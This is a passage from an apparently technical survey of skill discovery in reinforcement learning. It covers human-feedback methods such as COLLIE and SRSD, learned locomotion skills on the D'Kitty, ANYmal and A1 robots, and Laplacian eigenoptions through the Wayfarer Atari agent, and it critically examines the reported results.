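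The method also inherits the faults of its discovery reward. On three of five simulated robots in a room with hazards, LSD failed to learn useful skills, and HaSD had to rely mostly on the preferences. In that room, the robot's hazard sensor readings also had to be left out of φ's input because they disrupted LSD.

### Forty labels

COLLIE, the method of Luan and colleagues, needs far fewer answers. A person watches a stretch of 20 steps and calls it good, neutral or bad, and most experiments use 40 such labels. No network learns from them. Instead, COLLIE places each state in METRA's learned space, measures its distance to the nearest good, neutral and bad state, and computes a weight

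w(s) = (e^(−d_neutral) + 2e^(−d_good)) / (e^(−d_bad) + e^(−d_neutral) + e^(−d_good)).

This weight multiplies METRA's reward, as p does in DoDont, but it ranges from 0 to 2. A state at distance 1 from the nearest bad example, 2 from a neutral one and 4 from a good one gets a weight of 0.33. If the good and bad distances are swapped, the weight is 1.67, so the same movement gets five times the reward.

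The method assumes that states a few steps apart are usually about equally desirable, and METRA's space keeps such states close together. The assumption is weakest near hazards, where a robot can be one step from falling off a ledge. Luan and colleagues tested this by randomizing the labels near boundaries. On the task of staying in the northern quarter, the score fell modestly, from 1,333 to 1,084. They also prove that if the best possible guess about a state's label is wrong 10% of the time, the nearest-label guess is wrong at most 18.5% of the time. The proof assumes an unlimited number of labels, so it doesn't cover the case of only 40.

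COLLIE asks people about the behaviour that differs most from what they have already labelled. Each score below is the number of safe floor cells the skills visited minus the number of unsafe ones. For the half-cheetah, the cells are segments of a track. The last column shows the same method with weights that Luan and colleagues wrote by hand.

| Task | METRA | DoDont, adapted | COLLIE | Hand-written weights |
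|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stay in the northern quarter | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, stay within a circle | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid four holes | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Half-cheetah, stay on the right | −8 | 83 | 102 | 98 |
| Four-legged robot, stay north (images) | −201 | 115 | 128 | 113 |

Luan and colleagues gave DoDont no expert videos and trained its network on whatever the agent did. The comparison with DoDont is therefore not quite fair, though it is a reasonable test of what happens when no expert exists.

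METRA scores well among the holes because an agent can offset each unsafe cell by visiting one more safe cell. Only 75% of the cells METRA visited were safe, compared with 91% for COLLIE. These averages imply that METRA's skills entered roughly 600 unsafe cells and COLLIE's roughly 130, a large difference for a robot that breaks when it falls into a hole.

In one test, a high-level policy used frozen skills to steer the half-cheetah to goals, with a penalty for flipping. COLLIE's skills scored 45, hand-written weights 47, and the other methods between 10 and 33, though scores varied widely between runs. In another test, individual ant skills ran without further training and lost 20 points for each step outside a safe circle. The average skill scored −913 for COLLIE, −1,149 for METRA and +210 for DIAYN, whose ants stayed inside the circle because they barely moved.

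COLLIE's skills also missed the areas behind the holes. METRA rewards straight travel, so a skill that has gone around a hole continues parallel to its original direction and never turns into the area behind the hole. Hand-written weights left the same gaps, and so did a larger skill space. Luan and colleagues suggest adding an exploration bonus.

Their labels were also simulated, except in one test on the task of staying within a circle. In that test, people looked at drawings of the ant's path and gave 40 labels per run. The score was 361, compared with 362 for simulated labels.

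### Naming the behaviours

A single scale from bad to good can't express that a robot should both run and jump. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), people instead name the behaviour they see, for example "running", or mark it as irrelevant. SRSD, the paper's method, assigns each skill to one of the named classes. Its reward combines CIC-style terms for variety and recognisable skills with the log of the probability that a network trained on the labels gives to the assigned class. This last term has the same form as DIAYN's reward, except that people decide what the classes mean.

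Hussonnois and colleagues argue that when there are many kinds of behaviour, asking people to name behaviours uses their effort better than asking them to compare clips. If half of all behaviour is irrelevant and the rest is spread evenly over four classes, asking for a name yields information about a wanted class 50% of the time. A comparison about one chosen class is informative only if the first clip shows that class and the second doesn't, which happens 11% of the time. With 16 classes, the rate for comparisons falls to 3%, while the rate for names stays at 50%.

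With 1,400 labels, SRSD generally outperformed methods with no human input on four simulated robots. This is not very surprising, because the classes were the later test tasks and the simulated labels came from those tasks' rewards. HaSD is the fairer comparison because it received similar help. SRSD's advantage over HaSD was clear after further training on each task but uncertain before that.

In the one test with human labels, Hussonnois and colleagues gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes for a point moving around a room. About 30% differed from the labels the simulator would have given, often because a person accepted a path that ended just outside the target area. The resulting skills still looked much the same as those learned from the simulator's labels. Accepting such near misses matters little when the goal is to reach a place, but it could be dangerous near a hazard.

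Language can also guide skill discovery. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024), by Rho, Smith and others, starts from prompts for a language model, and Hussonnois and colleagues group it with methods that rely on prior knowledge fixed before training. A prompt is easier to write than a cost function, and a language model may identify dangers that the user did not list. But this helps only if the system can connect words such as "unsafe" to what the robot's joints are doing.

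### Does guidance bring the specification back?

Kim and colleagues conclude that fully unsupervised skill discovery is unsuitable for direct use in the real world, because it struggles with complex behaviour and may learn hazardous behaviour. They favour adding small amounts of easily obtained supervision. The opposing view is that skill discovery was meant to remove the designer's choices, and each of these methods brings some of them back.

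Both are partly right, but some human input looks unavoidable. SRSD set out to teach its half-cheetah to backflip, among other behaviours, while DoDont used videos of flipping as examples of what to avoid. An objective computed from motion alone could not have determined whether flipping was desirable.

The input also specifies less than a hand-built controller does. DoDont did not specify how the robot should place its legs or which directions it should run in, and eight videos were enough to rule out rolling. SRSD is closest to ordinary task design because its classes were the tasks.

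The experiments are weaker evidence for the practical claim that feedback replaces difficult specification. To simulate a person's answers, a researcher must first write down the rule the person would apply. An agent can use that rule directly, and in the COLLIE experiments hand-written weights beat the labels on all three ant tasks in the table. Feedback should matter most when nobody can write the rule, but the tests with real people were few and small, and they covered moving around a flat floor.

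### Hazards nobody foresaw

A constraint covers only the dangers its author anticipated. Hussonnois and colleagues make this objection to the 2023 safety critic, and it also applies to URSA, which would count a robot as safe while it walked upright towards a flight of stairs. DoDont's network is frozen before discovery starts, so its score for a movement unlike any in the videos it was trained on, such as dragging a leg, would be arbitrary.

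Feedback during training offers more because a person can object to new behaviour. HaSD's reward model changes after the next round of questions, and COLLIE deliberately selects unfamiliar behaviour for feedback. Until someone responds, however, COLLIE treats that behaviour as acceptable. A state equally far from good, neutral and bad examples has a weight of exactly 1, which leaves METRA's reward unchanged. SRSD is stricter because a behaviour that resembles none of the named classes should earn little from the relevance term, but the classes stay fixed throughout training.

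People can also object only to what they see. The human labellers for HaSD and COLLIE judged drawings of paths, which would not reveal an overheating motor or a cracked joint. Feedback comes only after the robot has acted, which is harmless in simulation, but a physical robot's first example of a new hazard could be an accident. All the feedback experiments ran in simulation, with hazards the researchers had defined before training.

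## Learned skills against hand-tuned controllers on legged robots, 2020 to 2026

In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) taught a physical robot skills without a task reward. They adapted DADS, which rewards skills for having predictable effects, and trained it on the D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints.

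### Twenty hours in a four-metre pen

The original DADS learned only from experience that the current policy had just collected, which took too much robot time. Off-DADS, the new version, reuses stored experience and recomputes each stored reward with the latest skill dynamics, because the old reward came from an outdated model of what each skill does. When it trains the skill dynamics, it also gives more weight to stored actions that the current policy would be likely to repeat. In simulation, off-DADS needed as little as a quarter of the experience that DADS did.

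Two robots trained for 20 hours over three days in a walled area four metres square. Cables carried power and data, and five cameras tracked the robots. They learned to stay upright in the first hour, moved almost at random for several more, and found a regular gait after five or six hours. By about hour 16 they could walk reliably in different directions, using two gaits.

Sharma and colleagues then ran randomly chosen skills for ten seconds each. The robot covered 2.17 metres on average and fell in one of 20 runs. A planner could also run the skills in sequence to walk the robot to a marked box without further learning, but the paper shows only a few example paths and gives no success rate.

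Training used no task reward but relied on two familiar aids, the x-y prior and a rule that ended an episode when the body tilted more than about 25 degrees.

A scripted routine for standing the robot back up was slow and unreliable, so a person often stood it up instead. People also tightened screws and replaced motors that random movement had worn out. Once the robot could walk, it ran out of room, so the team cut episodes from 200 steps to 60. The shorter episodes hurt learning, and training stopped while the reward was still rising.

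In *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues later described the resulting skills as relatively simple, with "undesirable motion artifacts". The cables may be partly responsible, since Sharma and colleagues report that the cables restrained the robot and led to simpler motions.

### Skills that can go slowly

Distance rewards fixed the problem of robots that barely move, but they led to skills that move too fast for hardware. In *Constrained Skill Discovery*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained LSD and METRA on a simulated ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot. Nearly all the resulting skills ran at high speed, so they could pass through a nearby place but not stop there.

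Their remedy restores the penalty that LSD had dropped from VIC's objective, while keeping LSD's limit on distances in the learned space. The length of z now sets how far the skill should go. With episodes of 300 steps, the reward is

r = 1 / (1 + σe), where e = ‖300 · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) − z‖²

and σ is a scaling constant. Take the skill z = (25, 0). The ideal step in the learned space is 25/300, or about 0.083, and it earns the full reward of 1. A step twice as long gives e = 625, which is exactly what standing still gives. Under LSD the longer step would have earned twice as much.

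The limit on φ stops a small movement from counting as a large one but allows the reverse, so a "slow" skill could in principle still sprint. Atanassov and colleagues acknowledge this and say it did not happen because the robot also received ordinary locomotion rewards for saving energy, moving smoothly, keeping the body level and avoiding unwanted contacts. These hand-chosen and hand-weighted rewards therefore help determine how fast the skills are.

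The real ANYmal walked to two target positions in succession and stopped at each. It chose its skill vector z using LSD's rule for heading to a goal, but z's length now mattered as well as its direction, and that length shrank as the robot approached. In simulation, LSD's skills kept overshooting the target. Adding a third dimension to z let the simulated robot also choose which way to face, but Atanassov and colleagues found that larger skill spaces were harder to train.

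### One part of z for each part of the state

One answer to that difficulty is to divide the skill variable. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of learning to drive. If every skill changes the car's speed, steering and headlights together, a high-level policy will struggle to turn on the headlights while keeping the car on course.

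Their method, DUSDi, splits the state into *factors*, such as speed, steering and lights, and splits z into the same number of components. Each component should control its own factor and leave the rest alone. Every component therefore has two discriminators, one that receives its own factor and one that receives everything else:

r = Σ [ log q(zⁱ | factor i) − λ log q(zⁱ | all other factors) ],

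summed over the components, with λ = 0.1. Suppose a component has five possible values. If the first discriminator gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 and the second can only guess, at 0.2, the component contributes −0.105 + 0.161 = 0.056. If the other factors also reveal the value with a probability of 0.9, the contribution falls to −0.095. Hu and colleagues keep λ below 1 because some leakage is unavoidable. A robot cannot move a mouse without moving its hand.

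Independent components make it easier to search for the right skill. Ten components with five values each make 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. If the components are independent, an agent can learn what every setting does in five trials by setting all ten to their first value, then all ten to their second, and so on. If some components depend on others, it needs more trials, though usually far fewer than 9.8 million.

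In simulation, Hu and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how far each component of z affected only one factor. DUSDi scored between 0.71 and 0.86 in three environments, while DIAYN with the same divided z scored below 0.02. A high-level policy then learned 13 tasks using the frozen skills. DUSDi beat DIAYN, and usually METRA, on tasks that required controlling several things at once, such as ten agents or a household robot with a remote control. It had little advantage on a two-legged walker, whose tasks only involve moving from place to place. *SUSD* (Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) keeps the divided z and adds a model that steers the agent towards the factors it has explored least.

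This assumes that someone has divided the state into sensible factors. Hu and colleagues also point out that a designer could go further and fix in advance which value of z goes with which state, instead of letting a discriminator learn the pairing. Training would then amount to teaching the agent to reach commanded goals. A velocity-tracking controller is an example, with "0.5" paired with half a metre per second. Discovered and hand-designed skills therefore differ by degree, and choosing the factors moves a method partway towards hand design.

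### METRA for position, DIAYN for heading

Cathomen and colleagues used the divided z on a real robot, the ANYmal-D. They reasoned that different factors call for different kinds of diversity. A reward for distance suits the robot's position, because it can keep walking away from where it started. A reward for being recognisable suits its tilt, because it would fall if it kept tilting further. In their system, a person chooses from position on the ground, velocity, rate of turning, body height, and roll and pitch, and assigns METRA or DIAYN to each chosen factor.

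With position and heading as the two factors, the reward at each step is

r = λ₁ r_position + λ₂ r_heading + λ₃ r_style + r_penalties.

The *factor weights* λ are chosen at random during training. They are never negative, and their squares add up to 1. The policy receives them as an input, so an operator can set them after training. With weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), the robot should walk in the commanded direction, stay close to its normal stance and ignore the heading command.

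The *style* reward describes that normal stance. It favours a level body 0.55 metres above the ground, small and smooth actions, and no contact between the ground and the thighs, shanks or body. In effect, it rewards standing still safely. It has its own weight, so it can be strong for one skill and weak for another. The penalties apply to every skill and cover torque, joint limits and turning upside down. The style reward and the penalties together contain 15 weighted terms.

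Cathomen and colleagues also used the symmetry of the robot's body, which looks the same when mirrored left to right or front to back. They added mirrored copies of every recorded step, with the skill mirrored to match. For METRA this is simple because z is a direction, so a skill that goes left becomes one that goes right. For DIAYN, z is closer to a list of labels, so the method swaps the labels in a fixed pattern. Mirroring left to right and then front to back equals a half turn, and the label swaps must follow the same rule, or the networks receive contradictory examples.

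Symmetry did not speed up learning and often lowered the scores of the METRA factors. However, robots trained with it turned equally well in both directions, while those trained without it often favoured one.

For the METRA factors, training starts with the usual objective and gradually switches to the version by Atanassov and colleagues, so that the robot can also learn slow skills. During training, a robot that travels more than 10 metres moves on to steeper slopes and stairs, and one that travels less than 5 metres moves back to easier terrain.

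Training in simulation converged within a day on one graphics card, and the policies then ran on the real robot without further learning. An operator set and combined the factors by hand to make the robot walk with its nose tilted or turn on the spot while crouching.

### What the style reward buys

To measure the effect of the style reward, Cathomen and colleagues trained five robots with it and five with its weight set to zero, all in simulation.

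| | Without style reward | With style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with illegal thigh contact | 4.04% | 0.03% |
| Steps with illegal shank contact | 0.75% | 0.12% |
| Steps with illegal body contact | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Position skill score | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Heading skill score | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The large fall in contacts is unsurprising, since the style reward subtracts 30 for each such contact. The skill scores are more informative, because a safety term could easily have reduced them. They measure how closely the robot's movement matches the commanded skill, so the style reward made the robot follow the skills more closely as well as more safely. The position score, though, depends on the direction of movement and not the distance, so a robot that moved slowly in the right direction would also score well.

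A second experiment compared ways of assigning the discovery methods. For each version, the team ran more than 10,000 skills, averaged the states each one visited, and measured diversity as the standard deviation of those averages. All versions included the style reward and the penalties.

| Discovery method | Position diversity | Heading diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, state undivided | 0.39 ± 0.18 | 1.07 ± 0.53 |
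| METRA, state undivided | 9.83 ± 0.81 | 0.21 ± 0.02 |
| DIAYN on both factors | 1.36 ± 0.33 | 1.81 ± 0.08 |
| METRA on both factors | 8.84 ± 1.41 | 0.27 ± 0.08 |
| METRA on position, DIAYN on heading | 8.78 ± 0.67 | 1.03 ± 0.48 |

The mixture of METRA and DIAYN is the only version that does reasonably well on both position and heading. Undivided METRA is slightly better on position, and DIAYN on both factors is clearly better on heading. Cathomen and colleagues say that the mixture outperforms any single method, which is true only when position and heading are considered together. They suggest that a method's success on one factor can look inflated when it struggles with the other, and a robot that hardly leaves its starting point does have more time to turn.

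### The navigation test

Cathomen and colleagues then trained a high-level policy on top of each set of frozen skills, and the same kind of policy on top of a hand-tuned velocity-tracking controller, which they call the oracle. They also trained a policy that commanded the joints directly, with no lower layer. In each episode, a simulated robot on rough terrain had 30 seconds to reach a random point up to 15 metres away, with a random target heading. The episode ended if the robot's body hit something.

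| Lower layer | Goals reached | Body collisions | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct joint control | 0.4% ± 0.0 | 99.6% ± 10.6 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| DIAYN, undivided | 3.4% ± 0.0 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 96.6% ± 0.0 |
| DIAYN on both factors | 3.9% ± 0.5 | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 96.0% ± 0.4 |
| METRA on both factors | 9.0% ± 5.2 | 59.3% ± 10.3 | 31.7% ± 3.2 |
| METRA, undivided | 30.0% ± 23.4 | 37.8% ± 53.2 | 32.2% ± 3.7 |
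| Mixed skills | 79.7% ± 42.4 | 1.2% ± 1.4 | 19.1% ± 18.5 |
| Hand-tuned velocity controller | 87.1% ± 42.7 | 5.2% ± 3.1 | 7.8% ± 11.1 |

The mixed skills came within eight points of the hand-tuned controller and had fewer collisions, but they ran out of time more often. The DIAYN skills were perfectly safe but almost useless because the robot hardly went anywhere.

The figures after ± are the published spreads, which the paper's other tables give as standard deviations over five training runs. These spreads look wrong. The three outcomes add up to 100%, so the spread for goals reached cannot exceed the sum of the other two spreads. That sum is about 20 points for the mixed skills and about 14 for the hand-tuned controller, but the published spreads are 42 and 43. Even with the smaller spreads, the eight-point gap is too small for the test to separate the mixed skills from the controller.

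The average rewards support the same conclusion, with the mixed skills earning 149 ± 29 and the hand-tuned controller 164 ± 21. Undivided METRA, the best single method, earned 82 ± 50, so the mixture's lead over it is probably real, though METRA's results varied widely.

Neither leading method was good at facing the right way. The heading error was 1.03 for the mixed skills and 1.07 for the hand-tuned controller. The errors are presumably in radians, because the direct policy's was 1.56 and a robot facing at random would average 1.57 radians. If so, both leading methods were about 60 degrees off on average.

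### A test that scores the chosen factors

The task scored position and heading, the same two factors that the designers had told the skills to vary, which weakens the result as evidence that discovery can replace design. The mixed skills take two numbers for where to go and two for how to turn, which is nearly the interface of a velocity controller. Designers supplied this interface in both cases, so the experiment compared two ways of training a robot to follow its commands.

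It did show that this second way works, since the robot learned to go where the high-level policy sent it without a hand-written reward for tracking a commanded speed. This saves less engineering work than it might seem, because discovery replaced only the tracking terms, and the remaining style reward and penalties cover much of what an engineer writes for any walking robot.

The designer had to choose the right factors and also know which method suits each one. With the same division of the state as the mixture, DIAYN on both factors reached 4% of the goals and METRA on both reached 9%. METRA on both factors covered as much ground as the mixture but hit things in 59% of its episodes, so position diversity did not predict success either.

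The 0.4% figure for direct joint control is weak evidence about direct control in general. Cathomen and colleagues describe that baseline as a basic policy, and Rudin and colleagues had already trained policies with no lower layer to cross gaps and pits, using a reward designed for that task.

A more revealing test would score something the factors leave out, such as whether the robot can duck under a pipe. Skills that vary position and heading might not help with this, but the velocity controller might fail too. The paper does not include such a comparison, though it does include several attempts to go beyond walking, most of which failed.

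### Boxes, walls and raised feet

In one experiment, Cathomen and colleagues put a 10-kilogram box, half a metre on each side, in the robot's environment and added the box's position and orientation as a factor. The robot rarely touched the box, so the new factor produced almost no reward. A curiosity bonus did not help, because the novelty wore off before the robot discovered that it could move the box. A bonus for states whose value was uncertain stayed high throughout training and led only to aimless behaviour.

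Cathomen and colleagues then froze a set of walking skills and trained a second layer on top, with METRA rewarding movement of the box. They also made the box easier to move. The robot now pushed the box effectively, but only by ramming it, because the walking skills had been trained without a box. They judge this unsafe for a real robot.

A second layer, trained with METRA on the robot's position, learned to spread the robot's movements across a space full of obstacles but struggled to avoid them, even with a distance sensor. The researchers suspect that it needed an outside signal that collisions are bad.

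Pressing a button requires a robot to raise one foot, but the robot did not learn to lift individual feet when the symmetry rule's mirroring was on. Without mirroring, it learned to lift only one of its four feet.

Many engineers still define the skills for moving boxes by hand. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) gives its planner two predefined skills, walking to a target and moving an object to a target. The planner chooses the order of the skills, the object and the destination.

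Robots trained with one skill per episode, as in DIAYN, also tended to "lock in", and their behaviour stayed the same when an operator changed the skill variable z during a run. Cathomen and colleagues think the policy learns to infer the skill from the robot's state. Their policy receives the robot's position on the ground, so when the robot is already far to the east, the policy can infer the east skill without using z. Drawing a new skill several times per episode during training fixed the problem. Without that change, a high-level policy would be switching skills with no effect on the robot's behaviour.

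The factor weights helped when four DIAYN factors competed, but they made no clear difference when the team split position into four quadrants, so the robot could satisfy at most one at a time. This is probably because each factor's own network still trained on all the data, including stretches when its weight was close to zero.

Cathomen and colleagues write that users of their method must still choose the factors, the algorithm for each, the hyperparameters and the terms that keep the robot safe. They would like to automate these choices and add hard safety guarantees. Cui and colleagues, who developed MOD-Skill, also aim to rely less on expert knowledge in future work.

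### Discovery in the service of a task

If the designer's knowledge of the task comes in anyway, it can come in openly. In their 2025 work on agile locomotion, Rho and colleagues gave a Unitree A1 an ordinary task reward, mostly for moving forward, and added METRA's reward as a way to explore:

r = r_task + λ r_diversity.

Here λ is a single number that SDAX adjusts during training to increase the task reward alone, while the policy trains on the sum. A slightly larger λ in the last update would have moved the policy's weights a little further along g_div, the direction that increases the diversity reward. That helps the task if g_div points roughly the same way as g_task, the direction that increases the task reward. So λ rises when the dot product g_task · g_div is positive and falls when it is negative. For example, if g_task = (2, 1), then g_div = (1, 1) gives a product of 3 and λ rises,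 while g_div = (−1, 0) gives −2 and λ falls.

Rho and colleagues tested this in simulation on a 48-centimetre gap, a 25-centimetre platform and a 29-centimetre crawl space. With METRA's reward, the robot learned to pass all three. It did worse with the task reward alone, the diversity reward alone, or a curiosity bonus in place of the diversity reward. DIAYN's reward was also less effective, which they attribute to small differences being enough to satisfy it. On the gap, the adjustable λ started at 10 and gradually fell during training, and it outperformed four fixed values between 0.01 and 10.

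The skills became more alike. At three points in training, Rho and colleagues measured what share of randomly chosen skills could do the task.

| Task | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 43% | 91% | 97% |
| Climb | 31% | 58% | 65% |
| Crawl | 20% | 55% | 60% |

Once one skill finds a way across, it earns more task reward, and the others pick up its behaviour because all the skills share one network. Rho and colleagues call this "positive collapse". It removes the need to search for the right skill afterwards, but it leaves the robot with something closer to one solution than to a set of skills for later tasks. SDAX therefore uses skill discovery for exploration rather than for its original purpose of building such a set.

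In the wall-jump task, the robot must run, leap at a vertical wall, kick off it and land. A person drew the body's path through the air but did not specify its orientation. With the task reward alone, the robot followed the path to the wall and crashed into it with its back, for a return of about 5.0. When Rho and colleagues also rewarded diversity in roll, pitch and yaw, the robot found an orientation that let it kick off and land, and the return rose to 9.5.

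On the real A1, the policies leapt a 46-centimetre gap, climbed the platform and crawled under a 27-centimetre bar. Before these tests, the team had to continue training with noisier sensor readings. It had kept the noise low until then because heavy noise made discovery unstable. A discovery reward depends on telling new states from old ones, and noise makes that harder.

For every manoeuvre, a person also chose which part of the state the diversity reward should vary: body height for climbing and crawling, forward speed for leaping, and orientation for the wall-jump. The curiosity bonus had the same hint on the three obstacles and still did worse, so the hint alone does not explain the results. But the hint is a strong one, because knowing that crawling is a matter of body height is already part of the solution. Choosing it is still less work than the earlier parkour method that Rho and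 colleagues set out to replace, whose designers wrote a reward penalising any overlap between the robot and imaginary obstacles.

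## Options built from the shape of the state space, 2017 to 2026

For each manoeuvre, Rho and colleagues chose which part of the robot's state should vary. Another family of methods gets this kind of guidance from the environment, by working out which states are hard to travel between. Graph methods of the early 2000s used the same information to find doorways. The newer methods turn a graph of the states into reward functions, one for each large-scale direction of travel. Since 2023, agents have learned these rewards from screen images while they explore.

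### Two rooms and a door

Suppose an agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, through two rooms of four cells each, joined by a single door cell. If each cell is a node and each possible move is a link, the *graph Laplacian* is the matrix L = D − A, where A has a 1 for every pair of linked cells and D has each cell's number of links on its diagonal. Multiplying L by a list of numbers, one per cell, gives each cell's number times its number of links, minus the sum of its neighbours' numbers.

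An *eigenvector* of L is a list e that this multiplication only rescales, and the scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. For the Laplacian, the eigenvalue also measures how abruptly the list changes from cell to cell:

eigenvalue = Σ (e(s) − e(s′))² over all links ÷ Σ e(s)² over all cells.

A list with the same number in every cell has an eigenvalue of 0 and carries no information about the layout. Every other eigenvector adds up to zero, so it has to rise somewhere. A rise inside a room crosses several links, and each one adds to the total, whereas only one chain of links runs through the door. The smoothest non-constant eigenvector therefore makes most of its change around the door. Here its eigenvalue is 0.19, and its values, scaled so that the largest is 1, are:

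| Left room | Left room | Door column | Right room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | −0.91 | wall | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| −0.91 | −0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The sign alone separates the rooms. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned such lists into rewards. In a small environment, each step from s to s′ earns

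r = e(s′) − e(s).

An agent that walks from the top left corner to the top right earns 0.09, 0.26, 0.64, 0.64, 0.26 and 0.09, a total of 2.00, and it loses reward whenever it turns back. METRA's reward has the same form, but its skill variable sets the direction. The option stops where no action leads to further positive reward, which here is the top right corner. Because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, −e is equally valid and gives a second option that crosses to the left. Machado and colleagues call these *eigenoptions*. Learning them requires neither a task reward nor a designer to specify that doors matter.

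### A few options hurt, many help

Less smooth eigenvectors change direction more often, so their options move the agent shorter distances. On an open 10 × 10 grid, the fourth eigenoption stops about twice as often as the second. On the four-room grid, the earliest options take the agent to whole rooms, and the fifth is the first to stop at the entrance to a doorway.

Machado and colleagues measured exploration by *diffusion time*, the expected number of decisions a randomly acting agent needs to get from one random state to another. Adding the first few eigenoptions lengthened diffusion time, but adding more made it much shorter than with primitive actions alone. With only a few options, one random choice can undo dozens of single steps, so the agent keeps moving between the same few places. Doorway options alone also lengthened diffusion time on the four-room grid, because an agent that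 keeps returning to doorways seldom reaches the corners. Jong and colleagues had found in 2008 that options could harm exploration in a similar way.

The agents that had to find a goal in the opposite corner did best with 64 options, a large number for a grid of about 100 cells. Each option takes time to learn, but these experiments computed the options from a complete map, so they don't show whether learning 64 options would be worthwhile for a single task.

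The team also tried the idea on Atari games, using the 1,024 bits of the console's memory as the state. In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a road, one option scored 28 points without using the game's reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, some options headed for staircases, ropes and doors, much like the subgoals that earlier researchers had specified by hand. The team found these examples by examining all 1,024 discovered options, because with incomplete data it could not rely on the smoothest ones being the most useful.

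### Joining the two furthest points

Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, chose options for exploration directly. *Cover time* is the expected number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every state. For n states it is at most about

n² ln n / λ₂,

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a rescaled Laplacian. A larger λ₂ means a better-connected environment and a lower bound. Their method for building *covering options* raises λ₂ by adding links:

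1. Compute the smoothest non-constant eigenvector.
2. Find the states with its highest and lowest values, and build one option from each to the other.
3. Add this link to the graph and start again.

In the two-room example, the first round joins the two outer corners in the table's top row. This raises the second-smallest eigenvalue of L from 0.19 to 0.59. Jinnai and colleagues proved that each round improves the bound, as long as the second-smallest eigenvalue is not repeated.

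On a four-room grid, eight covering options cut the expected cover time from 1,094.8 steps to 672.0, and eight eigenoptions cut it to 695.9. For simplicity, the comparison restricted eigenoptions to a single starting state, which removes one of their main advantages. The calculation also counts each option as one step, however many moves it takes, so the saving in actual moves must be smaller.

Covering options are hard to learn. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) points out that the agent is rewarded only when it reaches the target state, so it has no gradient to follow. With an eigenoption, the agent gets a small reward for every step in the right direction.

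### Mapping and exploring at once

An agent can only map the places it has visited, and it needs good options to visit distant ones. It can extend its map by repeating a cycle in which it gathers experience, computes eigenvectors from it, trains options on them and uses the options to go further next time. Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, made this cycle work from images, where nobody can list the states. They trained a network that outputs a few numbers for each image, with one penalty for changes between consecutive images and another for outputs that duplicate one another or shrink to zero. The outputs approximate the smoothest eigenvectors, which are called *eigenfunctions* when the inputs are images.

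The original stopping rule needs accurate value estimates, which neural networks rarely provide, so Klissarov and Machado gave every option a 1 in 10 chance of stopping at each step. The agent took the best action it knew at most steps and used options only to explore. On some exploratory steps, it followed a randomly chosen option until the option stopped.

In two first-person 3D navigation tasks, this was the only method tested that consistently earned reward, and the others included CIC and the curiosity bonus RND. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it reached about 2,500 points within a few million steps, although RND passed that score after 200 million steps in its original, much longer experiments. When the team closed most of the hallways in a nine-room grid partway through training, the agent recovered faster than competing agents.

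An agent that uses options only to explore loses their help with credit assignment. Kotamreddy and Machado (2025), in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, let an agent estimate the value of each eigenoption and choose it like any other action. With options computed in advance on small grids, this sped up learning. With options discovered during learning, most runs improved but a few went badly wrong. In those runs, the agent got near the goal but then chose another overvalued option, which moved it away before it had tried enough single steps. With image inputs, the gain was slight in the nine-room environment and absent in the four-room one.

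### Wayfarer

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tackled that problem in October 2026 with an agent called Wayfarer. It trains three separate networks at the same time, on the same memory of past play:

- **The representation network** turns screen images into six eigenfunctions. One is constant, and the agent discards it.
- **The skill network** learns two options for each of the other five, one rewarded for raising the eigenfunction and one for lowering it. That makes ten options.
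- **The main network** learns from the game's score. It estimates the value of all 28 choices, the 18 joystick actions and the ten options, and picks the highest. Random noise in its weights makes it explore.

When the main network picks an option, the option controls the joystick and has a 1 in 5 chance of stopping at each step, so it lasts five steps on average, or about a third of a second of play. The main network can then choose the same option again immediately.

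The representation changes as the agent sees more of the game, and the options change with it. An option that climbed down a ladder early in training may later do something else. Lintunen and Machado therefore let the agent learn useful behaviour as ordinary joystick actions too. When an option starts, the memory records the option as the agent's choice. At every later step, it records the joystick action that the option took. If an option walks to a ladder in five steps and the agent then scores points, the main network can learn that the option was a good choice at the first step and that the joystick actions were good choices at the other four. The agent can eventually repeat the walk without the option. Lintunen and Machado call this *distillation*.

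In one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the main network preferred options most often soon after the agent found a new room, well above the 36% expected from choosing evenly among the 28 options and joystick actions. It moved towards joystick actions as the room became familiar.

Distillation also changes how options affect credit assignment. In the 1999 framework, one update carries credit across the whole length of an option. Wayfarer's main network always updates its estimates over three steps, whether or not an option is still running. Any help with credit must therefore come mostly from the options' more direct routes, which leave fewer steps between a choice and its reward.

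### Ten hard games

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that earlier researchers had chosen because progress on them had been slow. It played each game five times, for 200 million frames, with the same settings throughout. The main comparisons, Rainbow and IQN, are strong agents that don't use options and, like Wayfarer, learn from a single stream of play. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game, trains inside it and collects experience from several copies of the game at once. The table gives average scores over the last tenth of training for the seven games that best separate the agents. All four agents beat the human reference score in *Freeway* and *Pong*, and all but IQN did so in *Surround*.

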